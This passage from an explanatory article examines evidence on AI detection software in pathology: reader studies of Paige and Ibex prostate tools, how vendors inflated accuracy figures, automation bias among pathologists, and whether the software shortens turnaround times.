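| Defer | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| No cancer (missed) | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| **356 slides without cancer** | | |
| Cancer | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Defer | 32.9 | 31.1 |
| No cancer | 314.9 | 318.6 |

With the software, sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 89.5% to 96.8% (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose by 1.1 points, from 88.4% to 89.5%, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.4). The interval for sensitivity is wide because it allows for differences between pathologists and between slides. If the 2,736 reads of cancer slides had been independent, the interval would have been about 6.3 to 8.4.

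Most of the gain came from deferrals. With the software, the average pathologist changed their answer on 13.3 cancer slides they had first called benign, but on 10.6 of these the new answer was "defer". In a hospital, extra stains would probably have settled most of these correctly, but they would also have added time and expense. The average pathologist deferred on about three more slides with the software than without it (59.6 against 56.7). If only a firm answer of "cancer" counts as a detection, sensitivity rose from 75.6% to 80.2%.

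The generalists gained more than the specialists, as these averages of the individual results in the decision summary show:

| | Sensitivity without | Sensitivity with | Specificity without | Specificity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 generalists | 89.1% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| 2 specialists | 92.1% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |

Two specialists are too few to represent specialists in general. One gained 5.3 points in sensitivity and the other 0.6. The generalists' average also depends heavily on two people who found only 73% and 75% of the cancers without the software and gained 24 and 19 points with it. The average gain for the other 14 pathologists was 5.3 points. One of those two generalists also accounts for almost all of the average rise in specificity. The software seems to help weak readers most, so a department would need to know how its own pathologists perform before expecting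 a gain of 7.3 points.

The FDA also reviewed a standalone test on 728 slides, again with many very small tumours. The software had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%. Even a flag on a cancer slide counted as a miss if the crosshair was in the wrong place, which accounted for eight of the 17 misses. Specificity was 96.7% on Memorial Sloan Kettering's own slides and 91.9% on slides from elsewhere. The FDA attributed the false flags to blur, pen marks and other artefacts.

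### The journal version

*Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment with slightly different numbers. It includes all 610 slides the pathologists read, whereas the FDA's analysis dropped 83 because some patients had contributed more than one. In the paper's analysis, sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% and specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%.

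Specificity is much higher here than in the FDA's version because Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct, on both benign and cancer slides. They reason that the extra tests would most likely have led to the right diagnosis. That may be true, but under this scoring a pathologist who deferred on every slide would have had 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

The software alone had a sensitivity of 97.4% on these slides, slightly higher than that of the pathologists who used it. It missed five slides, four with ASAP and one with a cancer of 0.2 mm. It correctly flagged a slide with a Grade Group 4 cancer covering 2% of the tissue. Twelve of the 16 pathologists had called that slide benign and one had deferred. After seeing the output, nine of these 13 called it cancer and four deferred. So the software can help pathologists detect high-grade cancers as well as low-grade ones,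 although one slide is not enough to estimate how often.

Raciti and colleagues also tried to rule out that a second look alone had produced the gain. They report that the software was right in all 341 reads in which a wrong answer became correct or became a deferral. But the software was right on about 95% of slides overall, so most corrections would have matched its output even if the pathologists had ignored it. The perfect match still suggests that the software contributed, but measuring how much would require a comparison group that looked twice without it.

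In an earlier experiment by the same group, pathologists waited four weeks between reads, and their sensitivity rose from 74% to 90% with a prototype of the software. This makes it less likely that the extra look explains the whole gain. However, the experiment was small and did not let pathologists defer, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

Neither version of the main study is independent. Paige funded the work and supported its design, analysis and writing. Fifteen of the 20 authors were employees who held shares in the company.

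### How 7.3% became 70%

The same result can be reported as a 7.3-percentage-point or a 70% reduction in missed cancers. If pathologists find 89.5% of cancers without the software and 96.8% with it, their miss rate falls from 10.5% to 3.2%. The absolute reduction is 10.5 − 3.2 = 7.3 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 7.3 ÷ 10.5, or about 70%. The slide counts in the decision summary match these figures, since 12.6 fewer misses is about 7% of the 171 cancer slides and 70% of the 18 that the average pathologist missed without the software.

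The FDA used the smaller figure in its press announcement. Its decision summary also calls the result a 7.3% "reduction in the number of false negative slides", which is easy to misread as a relative reduction. That wording may explain why El-Khoury and Zaatari wrote that the software reduced false negatives by 7.3%.

The larger figure comes from Paige. Raciti and colleagues write that the software reduced detection errors by 70%. In a December 2022 press release, Paige restated this as a "70% reduction in false negative diagnoses" and also reported a 24% reduction in false positive diagnoses. Pathology in Practice's *Published data from Paige shows increased accuracy of AI for digital pathology* repeated both figures. On its web page about the study, Paige puts the 70% in the headline and wrongly says there was a washout period.

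The arithmetic behind the 70% is correct, but "diagnoses" is the wrong word because the pathologists were giving a first impression of one slide, and most of the corrected misses became deferrals. The 24% is even less reliable because it leaves out deferrals on benign slides. By the FDA's count, false positives fell by about 9%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### Why neither figure counts patients

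The FDA acknowledged this limit, stating in its announcement that "the clinical study did not evaluate the impact on final patient diagnosis". In its decision summary, the agency expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%", for two reasons. First, a man usually has 12 to 14 cores taken, and cancer often appears in several of them, so a pathologist who misses it in one core may well find it in another. Second, in practice, a pathologist who has doubts orders more tests, which the study did not allow.

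Paige deliberately included many tiny tumours, which are easier to overlook, so the pathologists probably missed a larger share of cancers than they would in their normal work. They also knew no patient was waiting, and had up to seven days to read 610 slides. On the other hand, they might have been unusually alert, since nearly a third of the slides had cancer and they knew someone would check their answers.

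The starting miss rate is needed to convert a relative reduction into a number of patients. The eight specialists in the British audit described earlier missed about 17 cancers in 2,600 biopsies. If the software had prevented 70% of those misses, about 12 patients would have had a different diagnosis, or one in every 220. In a department that missed three times as many cancers, the figure would be one in 70. But nobody has shown that the 70% reduction applies to misses that remain after a pathologist has seen every slide and ordered extra stains.

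One hospital user's impression also suggests that the number is small. Pathologists at the University of Louisville can check their finished prostate cases with Paige's software. In Bristow (2024), *Cancer Diagnostics in the Age of AI*, Dibson Gondim of the university calls it "exceedingly rare" for them to miss even small cancers. Gondim still values the software as a safety net, which is reasonable because a rare miss can be serious, but that is a different claim from a 70% reduction in wrong diagnoses.

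### Finding metastases in lymph nodes

Paige also designed the best-known recent reader study of lymph nodes, *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency* (Retamero, Gulturk and colleagues, 2024). Three pathologists read 167 slides from people with breast cancer. Sixty-nine slides contained metastases, and the team deliberately included difficult ones. The study used a crossover design with a three-week gap and a random reading order.

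Average sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2%, a larger gain than in the prostate study. Yousef and colleagues point out that the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the software had no effect). It fell short of significance because only three pathologists took part. Two of them improved from an average of 74.5% to 93.5%, while the overall averages imply that the third went from about 94% to 93%. With so few pathologists, one of whom did no better, it is hard to predict how much the software would help another.

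The abstract and Paige's web page on the study both report the significant gain in two of the three pathologists and leave out the overall test. Almost any tool will look good if the readers who improved are singled out once the results are known. Still, all three pathologists ended up close to 93%, which is consistent with the prostate study, where the software brought weaker readers up to the level of stronger ones.

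The time saving is clearer. The average reading time fell from 129 to 58 seconds a slide (p < 0.001), and all three pathologists were faster. This is plausible for a task that consists largely of searching. The saving is in reading time, though, which is easily confused with turnaround time. In an interview with Bristow, the Paige executive Retamero was asked about turnaround times and answered that pathologists take 25% to 50% less time over the same tasks.

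Small studies of other lymph-node tools have given similar results. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Global Breast Cancer Care* cites an earlier study by Steiner and colleagues, in which pathologists detected 91% of micrometastases (very small deposits) with software and 83% without. In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, four pathologists read 105 slides from several kinds of cancer. Their sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3% with the software, and the largest time saving was on micrometastases, at an average of 26.5 seconds a slide.

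### Grading prostate cancer

Pathologists disagree about grade more often than about whether cancer is present, so software might help more with grading. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) tested this with a system they had built at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The system outlines cancerous glands in a different colour for each Gleason pattern and suggests a Grade Group.

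Bulten and colleagues had 11 qualified pathologists and three trainees grade 100 biopsies without the software, then grade them again with it at least three months later. They measured each reader's agreement with the consensus of three specialists, using a weighted kappa in which an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. The readers' median kappa rose from 0.799 to 0.872 (p = 0.019), while the software alone scored 0.854.

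The gain again depended on the reader. Ten of the 14 readers had scored below the software when working alone, and nine of them improved with its help. None of the four who had scored above it improved, but they lost very little, as no reader's kappa fell by more than 0.013.

Everyone graded without the software first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. To check whether the readers had remembered the slides, Bulten and colleagues mixed in 60 new biopsies. The readers did even better on those (0.910), so memory seems an unlikely explanation. But the software also scored higher on the new biopsies, which suggests they were easier, and the readers could also have become better at grading in general.

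In a second, more convincing experiment, twelve of the readers graded 87 biopsies with and without the software, two weeks apart. Their agreement with an international panel (kappa) rose from 0.733 without the software to 0.786 with it (p = 0.003), and all but one of the readers improved. This gain is smaller than in the first experiment but probably closer to what another hospital could expect, because the slides came from a different laboratory and scanner.

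The readers also agreed more with one another when they used the software, with kappa rising from 0.737 to 0.859. Consistency is useful to patients, whose treatment should not depend on which pathologist reads the biopsy. But agreement does not establish accuracy, because readers who all copied the same wrong grade would also agree. Most readers said the software made them faster, but nobody timed them.

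### When the software is wrong

Pathologists may diagnose cancer in benign tissue because the software falsely flagged it, or drop a correct suspicion because the software did not flag it. Researchers call this automation bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes a related problem, false confirmation, in which a matching error by the software reassures a pathologist who is already wrong.

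In the Paige study this harm was small. Raciti and colleagues counted 54 reads, out of 9,760, in which a correct answer or a deferral became wrong after the pathologist saw the software's output. In 85% of these, the pathologist followed the software. The software wrongly flagged 22 benign slides, which accounted for 352 reads. In 12 of those reads the pathologist switched from benign to cancer, but deferring was more common. On one such slide, seven pathologists had correctly answered benign, but after seeing the false flag, six deferred and one called it cancer.

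Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues looked for this harm in a crossover study of larynx biopsies, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025). Eight French pathologists read 115 slides with and without software that classified each slide as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (precancerous change), or invasive cancer. The software showed its answer from the start, as in a concurrent read.

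With the software, the pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, so misses fell from about 54 to 35 in 312 reads. In 19 of the 35 misses, the software was wrong too. These 19 came from six slides, and on four of them, pathologists who had found the cancer without the software missed it with the software. The less experienced pathologists made the worst errors, accepting the software's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. The software displayed a low confidence score for all six slides, which should have warned the pathologists. In most of the other misses, the software had correctly identified cancer and the pathologist disagreed, so too little trust in the software caused almost as many misses as shared errors did.

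Time pressure might make pathologists rely more on software. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, a figure laboratories need before some genetic tests. The participants first worked without software and then, two weeks later, with software that was accurate on only about half the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had already reported the main results of this experiment in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*.

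The average error fell with the software, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. With the software's advice, 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the correct side and 38 moved the other way, so decisions based on that minimum could get worse even when the average error fell.

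The 38 harmful changes are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates. Those estimates include every case in which the software was right, so the risk when it is wrong must be higher. But some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the software. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week could easily estimate 23% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without the software to see how often that happens.

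The countdown did not make harmful changes more common, with 19 in each condition. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (off by 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it), but 19 cases per condition are too few for a firm conclusion. There is better evidence that participants moved closer to the software's estimate when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the estimate and 1 means adopting it, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). More experienced participants relied on the software less.

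Much larger effects have appeared in radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

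Those figures are probably too pessimistic for prostate detection software. Paige Prostate is wrong on about 5% of slides, not 30%, and its crosshair marks a spot the pathologist can check, which is easier than verifying a rating or a percentage. A second read gives further protection because the pathologist has to commit to an answer first. That protection depends on pathologists still reading the whole slide carefully after months of seldom seeing the software fail, and a week-long reader study cannot test this.

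## Second reads of biopsies first reported as benign

In the Paige reader study, pathologists saw the software's output on every slide. A laboratory can instead run detection software only on biopsies its pathologists have already called benign, because that group includes every patient whose cancer they missed entirely. A pathologist then looks again at any slide the software flags.

Researchers can test whether the software finds cancers that pathologists missed by running it on old biopsies reported as benign and having experts re-read the slides it flags. The cancers found this way were missed in routine work rather than in a reader study.

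The common comparison between the software and the original pathologists is meaningless in this design, though, because the researchers select only biopsies that those pathologists reported as benign. The pathologists therefore have a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, however good they are. Software that flagged half of the cases at random would have a sensitivity of about 50% and would seem to beat them.

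### The "13% rate of missed cancers"

In February 2025, Ibex Medical Analytics announced that the FDA had cleared its prostate tool, Prostate Detect, which is listed in the FDA's files as Galen Second Read. According to the press release, the software "identified a 13% rate of missed cancers" among consecutive patients with an initial benign diagnosis. A footnote attributes this figure to unpublished studies submitted to the FDA.

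The trade magazine CAP TODAY (2025) repeated the 13% figure and attributed it to the company. The figure is a share of benign reports, but Clarke (2025) wrote in Urology Times that pathologists without AI missed 13% of the cancer cases that the AI identified.

The summary that the FDA (2025) published with the clearance gives the software's sensitivity and specificity in this study, but not the number of cases it flagged or the number that experts confirmed, so a reader can't recompute the 13% from it. The agency's longer decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* (2025), includes these counts.

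The study, AIDER-2, covered 347 cases (5,942 slides) from two US laboratories and one outside the US. The software flagged 573 slides from 202 cases. Two expert pathologists reviewed each flagged slide, and a third settled any disagreement. They confirmed cancer or ASAP in 46 of the 347 cases (13.3%).

The percentage is correct, but "missed cancers" is the wrong term for it because some of the 46 cases may have had only ASAP. The decision summary does not report how many. If half did, the rate of missed cancer would be 6.6%.

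There is a reasonable case for counting ASAP, since a man with a suspicious finding needs closer follow-up than a man with a benign biopsy. *False-negative Prostate Needle Biopsies*, a 2010 study by Wolters, van der Kwast and colleagues, also defined a false negative as missed cancer or missed ASAP, well before these products existed. It examined biopsies reported as benign from 196 men in a screening trial. But two competent pathologists can disagree about whether a few glands are suspicious or benign, and if the expert panel calls them suspicious, the study records an error by the first pathologist.

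The experts may also have had less information than the first pathologist. The decision summary mentions that experts could see extra stains in Ibex's other study, described below, but does not mention this for AIDER-2. If the first pathologist had cleared a doubtful area with IHC, an expert who saw only the standard stain could still reasonably call it ASAP. The summary also does not state whether the experts knew which slides the software had flagged.

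These uncertainties may partly explain why 13% is so far above the 1.8% false-negative rate in the British audit of specialists, which also used biopsies without a cancer diagnosis as its denominator. The laboratories may also have missed more cancers than the specialists did. A missed cancer in this study would still matter more than most of the overlooked areas in the re-reading studies described earlier, because these men had no cancer diagnosis from any other core. Whether a diagnosis would have changed their treatment depends largely on the grade, which the FDA's documents do not give for the 46 cases.

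### How accurate the software was in AIDER-2

To estimate how many cases the software had missed, the experts reviewed every slide from a random sample of the remaining cases. Among 71 cases without a flag, they found two with cancer or ASAP. They found two more among 46 cases whose flags they had rejected, and in both, the suspicious tissue was on a slide the software had not flagged. Scaled up to the whole study, those four cases correspond to about 11 misses. The software therefore found 46 of about 57 cases, which gives the reported sensitivity of 80.8%. Because the sample contained only four misses, the estimate could easily have been several percentage points higher or lower.

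| AIDER-2 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per slide | 81.0% | 91.6% | 14% |
| Per case | 80.8% | 46.9% | 23% |

Specificity is much lower per case than per slide because false flags add up over a patient's slides. The average case here had 17 slides, and at one laboratory the average was 37. The software flagged more than half of the men who had neither cancer nor ASAP. A laboratory that used it this way would have to reopen 202 of the 347 cases first reported as benign, and in 156 of them the experts found nothing on the flagged slides.

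Ibex's press release gives a very different impression, with a "99.6% positive predictive value (PPV) for cancer heatmap accuracy". That figure comes from a separate test of whether the heat map marks the right spot, and none of the test's figures is the chance that a flagged patient has cancer. Pathologists outlined the cancer on 31 slides and added nine benign ones, and the researchers checked the heat map against the outlines pixel by pixel. In the hottest part of the map, 99.6% of the pixels were cancer, averaged over the 27 slides that had such an area. But that part covered only a quarter of the cancer on an average slide. Across the whole coloured area, 31% of the pixels were cancer.

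### From a flag to a corrected diagnosis

A flag corrects an error only if the pathologist looks again and changes the diagnosis. Ibex measured how often this happens in a reader study called AIDER-1, which the FDA summary also describes. Twelve pathologists at four laboratories, ten of them generalists, read 772 slides, one per patient. Three pathologists read each slide, both with and without the software. The researchers heavily enriched the set, so that just over half of the slides (396) had cancer or ASAP, and deliberately included many tumours smaller than 0.5 mm.

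| All readings | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.5% (1,074 of 1,187) | 93.9% (1,115 of 1,187) |
| Specificity | 91.1% (1,027 of 1,127) | 87.9% (991 of 1,127) |

Both changes were statistically significant. The pathologists missed cancer or ASAP in 113 readings without the software. With it, they corrected 41 of these (36.3%, 95% confidence interval 28.0 to 45.5) but also changed 36 correct benign readings to positive.

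No reading changed from positive to benign, because the product only rechecks biopsies that a pathologist has diagnosed as benign. Used this way, it can raise sensitivity or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise specificity, because it cannot correct false positives. The researchers held the two sessions two weeks apart. Separate readings that far apart would normally produce a few reversals in both directions, so the published figures probably compare each diagnosis before and after the flag instead.

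The 36% is far below the 81% of positive slides that the software flagged in AIDER-2. The slides were different, so the software may have flagged a smaller share here, which would explain part of the gap. But if it also flagged 81% of the 113 missed slides, or about 92, the pathologists accepted fewer than half of those correct flags.

They may have had good reason to hesitate, because looking again at the standard stain often doesn't settle a difficult slide. In the study of slides that had needed IHC, Blilie and colleagues had a pathologist use only the standard stain to re-read the 22 cancers their software had missed. The pathologist left 16 of them undecided and asked for IHC. The AIDER-1 pathologists also had only the standard stain and had to answer positive or benign. They could note that they would have wanted IHC or a colleague's opinion, but the FDA's documents do not report how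 often they did so. With extra stains, they might have corrected more of the flagged diagnoses.

The pathologists also responded to the flags very differently:

| | Misses corrected | New false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Pathologist 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| Pathologist 6 | 6 of 17 | 0 |
| Pathologist 7 | 10 of 13 | 8 |
| Pathologist 12 | 8 of 9 | 11 |
| The other seven | 17 of 63 | 16 |

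Pathologists 7 and 12 made 18 of the 41 corrections and 19 of the 36 new false positives. They seem to have accepted most flags, right or wrong. Pathologist 6 corrected six misses with no new false positives, so it is possible to use the flags selectively, but one person is weak evidence. With this much variation, the average of 36% is a poor guide to what any particular pathologist would do.

### Weighing corrections against false alarms

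In AIDER-1, corrections slightly outnumbered new false positives (41 to 36). That balance depends on the enriched set, in which about one in ten of the readings that started as benign were wrong (113 of 1,140). In an ordinary laboratory, far fewer slides reported as benign contain cancer.

Suppose pathologists call 1,000 slides benign and are wrong about 20 of them. This is an assumption, but it is close to the 1.7% that the researchers estimated in AIDER-2. At the AIDER-1 rates, the pathologists would correct 36.3% of the 20, which is about seven. They would also wrongly change 3.5% of the 980 benign slides, which is about 34. The same sum for other miss rates looks like this:

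| Wrong among 1,000 slides called benign | Corrected | Still missed | New false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 35 |
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 34 |
| 100 | 36 | 64 | 32 |

Corrections outnumber new false positives only when more than about 9% of the slides reported as benign were misread. The pathologists would also have to review many flags that they then dismissed. At the AIDER-2 rates, the software would flag about 100 of the 1,000 slides in the middle row.

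The FDA notes in its summary that laboratories can manage the loss of specificity with measures such as additional stains. This is reasonable, because few pathologists would diagnose cancer from a small doubtful area without IHC. Most of the 34 would probably be called benign again after staining, and few would end in a wrong cancer diagnosis.

But each stain takes staff time and delays the report. If the pathologist ordered IHC for every slide in the middle row that now looked positive, the laboratory would stain 41 slides to confirm seven. A very small suspicious area may also be gone by the next section of tissue, and even a good stain can't give a clear answer in every case. A man whose slide stays doubtful may be diagnosed with ASAP, and perhaps have another biopsy, because of a flag on benign tissue.

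Five false alarms for each correction could still be worthwhile, because missing an aggressive cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary stain. The benefit would be less clear if most of the corrected misses were tiny Grade Group 1 cancers, and the FDA's documents do not give the grades of the cancers in the 41 corrected readings.

### Routine use in two laboratories

The AIDER-1 pathologists knew that half of their slides contained cancer and couldn't order stains, so pathologists in routine practice may respond differently to flags. Two laboratories have reported their results from using Ibex's software as a second read on current cases.

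Pantanowitz and colleagues (2020) described the smaller deployment, which covered 941 cases and 11,429 slides. The software raised 560 cancer alerts. Pathologists ordered more sections or stains after 51 of them (9%), and two of those led to a third opinion. The paper describes one missed cancer that the software caught. The software also raised 90 alerts for possible higher-grade cancer. According to Health Exec's *Prostate algorithm may be ready for routine clinical practice*, doctors at UPMC in Pittsburgh led the study and Ibex sponsored it.

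This suggests that the staining burden could be smaller than the AIDER-1 figures imply, because the pathologists dealt with nine in ten alerts without ordering anything. They still had to look at every alert, though, and pathologists who dismiss that many will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

The larger report comes from CorePlus, an independent laboratory in Puerto Rico. *Validation and three years of clinical experience in using an artificial intelligence* (Santa-Rosario, Gustafson and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,267 cases and 122,441 slides from June 2020 to May 2023. Pathologists made a diagnosis, the software checked every slide, and the assigned pathologist resolved any alert before signing the report, sometimes after consulting a colleague.

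The pathologists had called 4,385 cases benign. The software raised a cancer alert on 1,733 of them (39.5%), and the pathologists then revised 136. The text of the paper gives 128 instead, but 136 matches both the yearly figures and the percentages calculated from them. The result looks larger or smaller depending on the denominator:

| Denominator | Share revised |
|---|---|
| All 9,267 cases | 1.5% |
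| 4,385 cases first called benign | 3.1% |
| 1,733 benign cases with an alert | 7.8% |

Santa-Rosario and colleagues lead with the figure in the first row, which they call "AI Impact", a term they have trademarked. They add 24 cases in which the software prompted a change of grade, bringing their overall figure to 1.8%. The figure in the second row, which should be compared with Ibex's 13%, is about a quarter as large. The third row shows that the pathologists reopened about 13 cases for each one they revised.

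Several things could explain the gap between 3.1% and 13%. The Ibex study used outside experts, who may have been more willing to call a small area ASAP than the pathologists who had just called it benign. The CorePlus pathologists may have missed less on the first read, or they may have seen so many false alerts that they sometimes rejected correct ones. The proportion of benign cases revised fell from 3.6% in the first year to 2.4% in the third, which could be because the pathologists had learned from the software or because they were paying less attention to it.

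The effect also varied between pathologists, from under 1% of cases for one to more than 3.5% for another. This agrees with the reader studies, in which the readers who missed the most cancers had the most to gain from AI.

CorePlus tested the software on 101 of its own cases before introducing it. The software detected 96.6% of the slides with cancer, well above the 81% in AIDER-2, where a pathologist had already missed every positive slide. The two tests used different software versions and scanners, but cancers that pathologists miss are probably harder for software to detect as well. In the CorePlus test, the software also raised alerts on 17 slides from 12 benign cases, and all 17 were false alarms. Most of these slides showed atrophy or inflammation, and three showed glands from the seminal vesicle, which lies next to the prostate.

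The Puerto Rican report is useful because it covers every case over three years, but nobody outside the laboratory reviewed the 136 revised diagnoses, so some of them may have been wrong. Nobody systematically re-read the benign cases without an alert, so the number of cancers that both the pathologist and the software missed is unknown. The paper also gives no grades, tumour sizes or treatment outcomes for the revised cases. Santa-Rosario and colleagues say the software may find cancers whose treatment would do more harm than good.

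Pathologists may have taken less care because they knew the software would check their work, which could have caused some of the 136 misses. A comparison with the years before 2020, or with pathologists working without the software, would help to test this. Two of the five authors, including the lead author, own shares or other equity in Ibex. The study had no specific outside grant.

### Signs of cancer in tissue that contains none

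Software might also help a man whose biopsy missed the tumour. In that case the pathologist was right to call the slides benign, because the cancer was elsewhere in the prostate. But a tumour can alter the normal tissue around it, and software may be able to detect those changes.

Chelebian, Avenel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at the universities of Uppsala and Umeå in Sweden, in *Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI*. They used benign biopsies from men with raised levels of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Some of the men were diagnosed with cancer within 30 months, while the others stayed free of cancer for at least eight years. The researchers matched the two groups for age, PSA and year of diagnosis so that the software couldn't rely on those differences.

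They trained the network with multiple instance learning, the method Paige used, but labeled each slide by the patient's later diagnosis. A slide counted as positive if the man turned out to have cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher. The tissue the network relied on most often had more collagen and less smooth muscle around the glands.

The final test set contained 43 men, 12 of whom later had a Grade Group 2 to 5 cancer. The software flagged 11 of those 12, along with about 10 of the 31 men who stayed free of cancer or had only Grade Group 1 disease. The AUC was 0.82, well below the values above 0.98 that are common for software that detects cancer on the slide itself. The 92% sensitivity is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 patients from one hospital. Significant cancer would probably be less common among unselected men with a benign biopsy than in this group, so a larger share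 of the flags would be false.

Uppsala University's press release, *AI can find cancer pathologists miss*, describes the result as finding cancer that pathologists had overlooked and reports that half of the men developed aggressive cancer. Of the 213 men in the paper's final group, 88 were later diagnosed with cancer, 31 of them with Grade Group 1 and 57 (27% of the group) with a higher grade. The paper assumes that the first biopsies contained only benign tissue and describes no new expert review to confirm this. A few could therefore contain overlooked cancer, but the study was not designed to find it.

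In a similar study by Liu and colleagues, software that used benign cores and clinical information detected 70% of Grade Group 5 cancers but only about 30% of low-grade ones, according to the review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*. The Swedish software, by contrast, did worse on Grade Groups 4 and 5 than on the intermediate grades. Chelebian and colleagues suggest that some fast-growing tumours were still too small, or too far from the needle, to have changed the sampled tissue.

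If the software flags a possible missed cancer, a pathologist can examine the spot, order IHC and correct the report, often within days. If it flags benign tissue that only suggests a tumour nearby, the original report is still correct and no stain can confirm the suspicion, so the man would need an MRI scan or another biopsy. At the false-positive rate in the Swedish test, about a third of the men without significant cancer would be sent for an unnecessary scan or biopsy.

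## Reading time and turnaround time

Makers also claim that their software speeds up diagnosis. Most of the figures behind this claim are reading times, in seconds or minutes. Patients wait days for a diagnosis, and reading the slides takes up very little of that time.

### Where the days go

A fast laboratory can report a biopsy the day after it arrives. *Digital transformation of a routine histopathology lab* describes this routine at the Technical University of Munich's pathology institute, which produces about 200,000 slides a year. Staff cut up the tissue on the day it arrives and leave it overnight to dehydrate. The next day they embed, cut and stain it, and a pathologist reports the case. When the institute moved to digital reading, it ruled out overnight scanning, which many laboratories use, because it didn't want to lengthen this turnaround.

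Other hospitals take much longer. Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust's *Histopathology turnaround times* (2026) reports that urology specimens took an average of 13.3 days at one of the trust's sites and 9.2 days at another between April and June 2026. Cutting and staining don't take a week, so these specimens probably spend most of their time waiting for somebody to work on them.

| Part of the wait | How detection software could shorten it |
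|---|---|
| Transport to the laboratory | It can't |
| Processing, cutting and staining | It can't |
| Scanning | It can't, and it needs the scan before it can start |
| Waiting in the pathologist's queue | By moving suspicious cases forward, or by freeing pathologists' time |
| Reading | By pointing to suspicious areas |
| Extra stains | If the pathologist needs fewer |
| Second opinion | If the pathologist asks for fewer |
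| Writing and authorising the report | By filling in part of the report |

Turnaround as defined here excludes transport, because it happens before the laboratory receives the specimen, although the patient waits through it too. Researchers start and stop timing at different points, according to the review *Digitization of Pathology Labs* (2023), so two "turnaround times" may cover different parts of the table.

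At one of the Articulate Pro hospitals, cases took an average of 163 hours before the hospital introduced the software, including 97 hours after the laboratory passed the case to the pathologist. Browning and colleagues could separate laboratory time from pathologist time only at this hospital. Pathologists spend little of those 97 hours reading the case. In *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* (Chatrian, Colling and colleagues, 2021), three specialists in Oxford timed themselves with stopwatches and took an average of 18 minutes to read and report a prostate case without IHC, and 33 minutes with it.

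### Saved minutes and avoided stains

If a biopsy fills 12 slides and the pathologist spends two minutes on each, software that halves the reading time saves 12 minutes. If the software makes the pathologist confident enough not to order IHC, the report can go out a day or more sooner. Chatrian and colleagues write that IHC usually takes one to three days. The laboratory has to cut the tissue block again and stain the new section, and the pathologist then has to find time to return to the case.

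They also audited a year of prostate biopsies in Oxford. Average turnaround was 7 days and 10 hours for the 380 cases with IHC and 4 days and 5 hours for the 576 without. The 77-hour gap is almost 400 times the 12 minutes saved on reading. IHC doesn't account for the whole gap, because the cases that need it are also harder.

The average time saved per patient would be much less than 77 hours. The Oxford pathologists ordered IHC in about 40% of cases. If software let them avoid a quarter of those requests, one case in ten would finish up to 77 hours sooner, and the average turnaround time over all cases would fall by up to about eight hours.

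Even that assumes the pathologist can avoid IHC for the whole case. A report that needs the stain on one slide is delayed about as long as one that needs it on five, so staining fewer slides may not reduce the number of delayed reports by the same proportion. Blilie and colleagues also point out that some laboratories order IHC for every prostate biopsy in advance. In those laboratories, avoiding a stain would save money but little or no time.

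Software could also order the stain earlier. In the Oxford audit, pathologists requested IHC an average of two days after a case arrived, mostly because the case was waiting for its first review. Chatrian and colleagues built a tool that requests IHC as soon as the standard slides have been scanned, so that both sets are ready for that review. On 222 stored slides, its decisions matched those of three pathologists 98%, 76% and 67% of the time. The pathologists agreed with one another on only 61% to 64% of slides, so such a tool has no clear right answer to learn. At its most cautious setting, it might miss 40% of the cases that needed IHC.

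Faster reading can shorten turnaround indirectly. A pathologist who saves 12 minutes on each of ten cases frees up two hours. Men waiting for prostate biopsy results get them sooner if the pathologist spends that time on the biopsies in the queue, but not if it goes to meetings or other kinds of specimen. A study that measures only reading time doesn't show which will happen.

### Speed claims at launch

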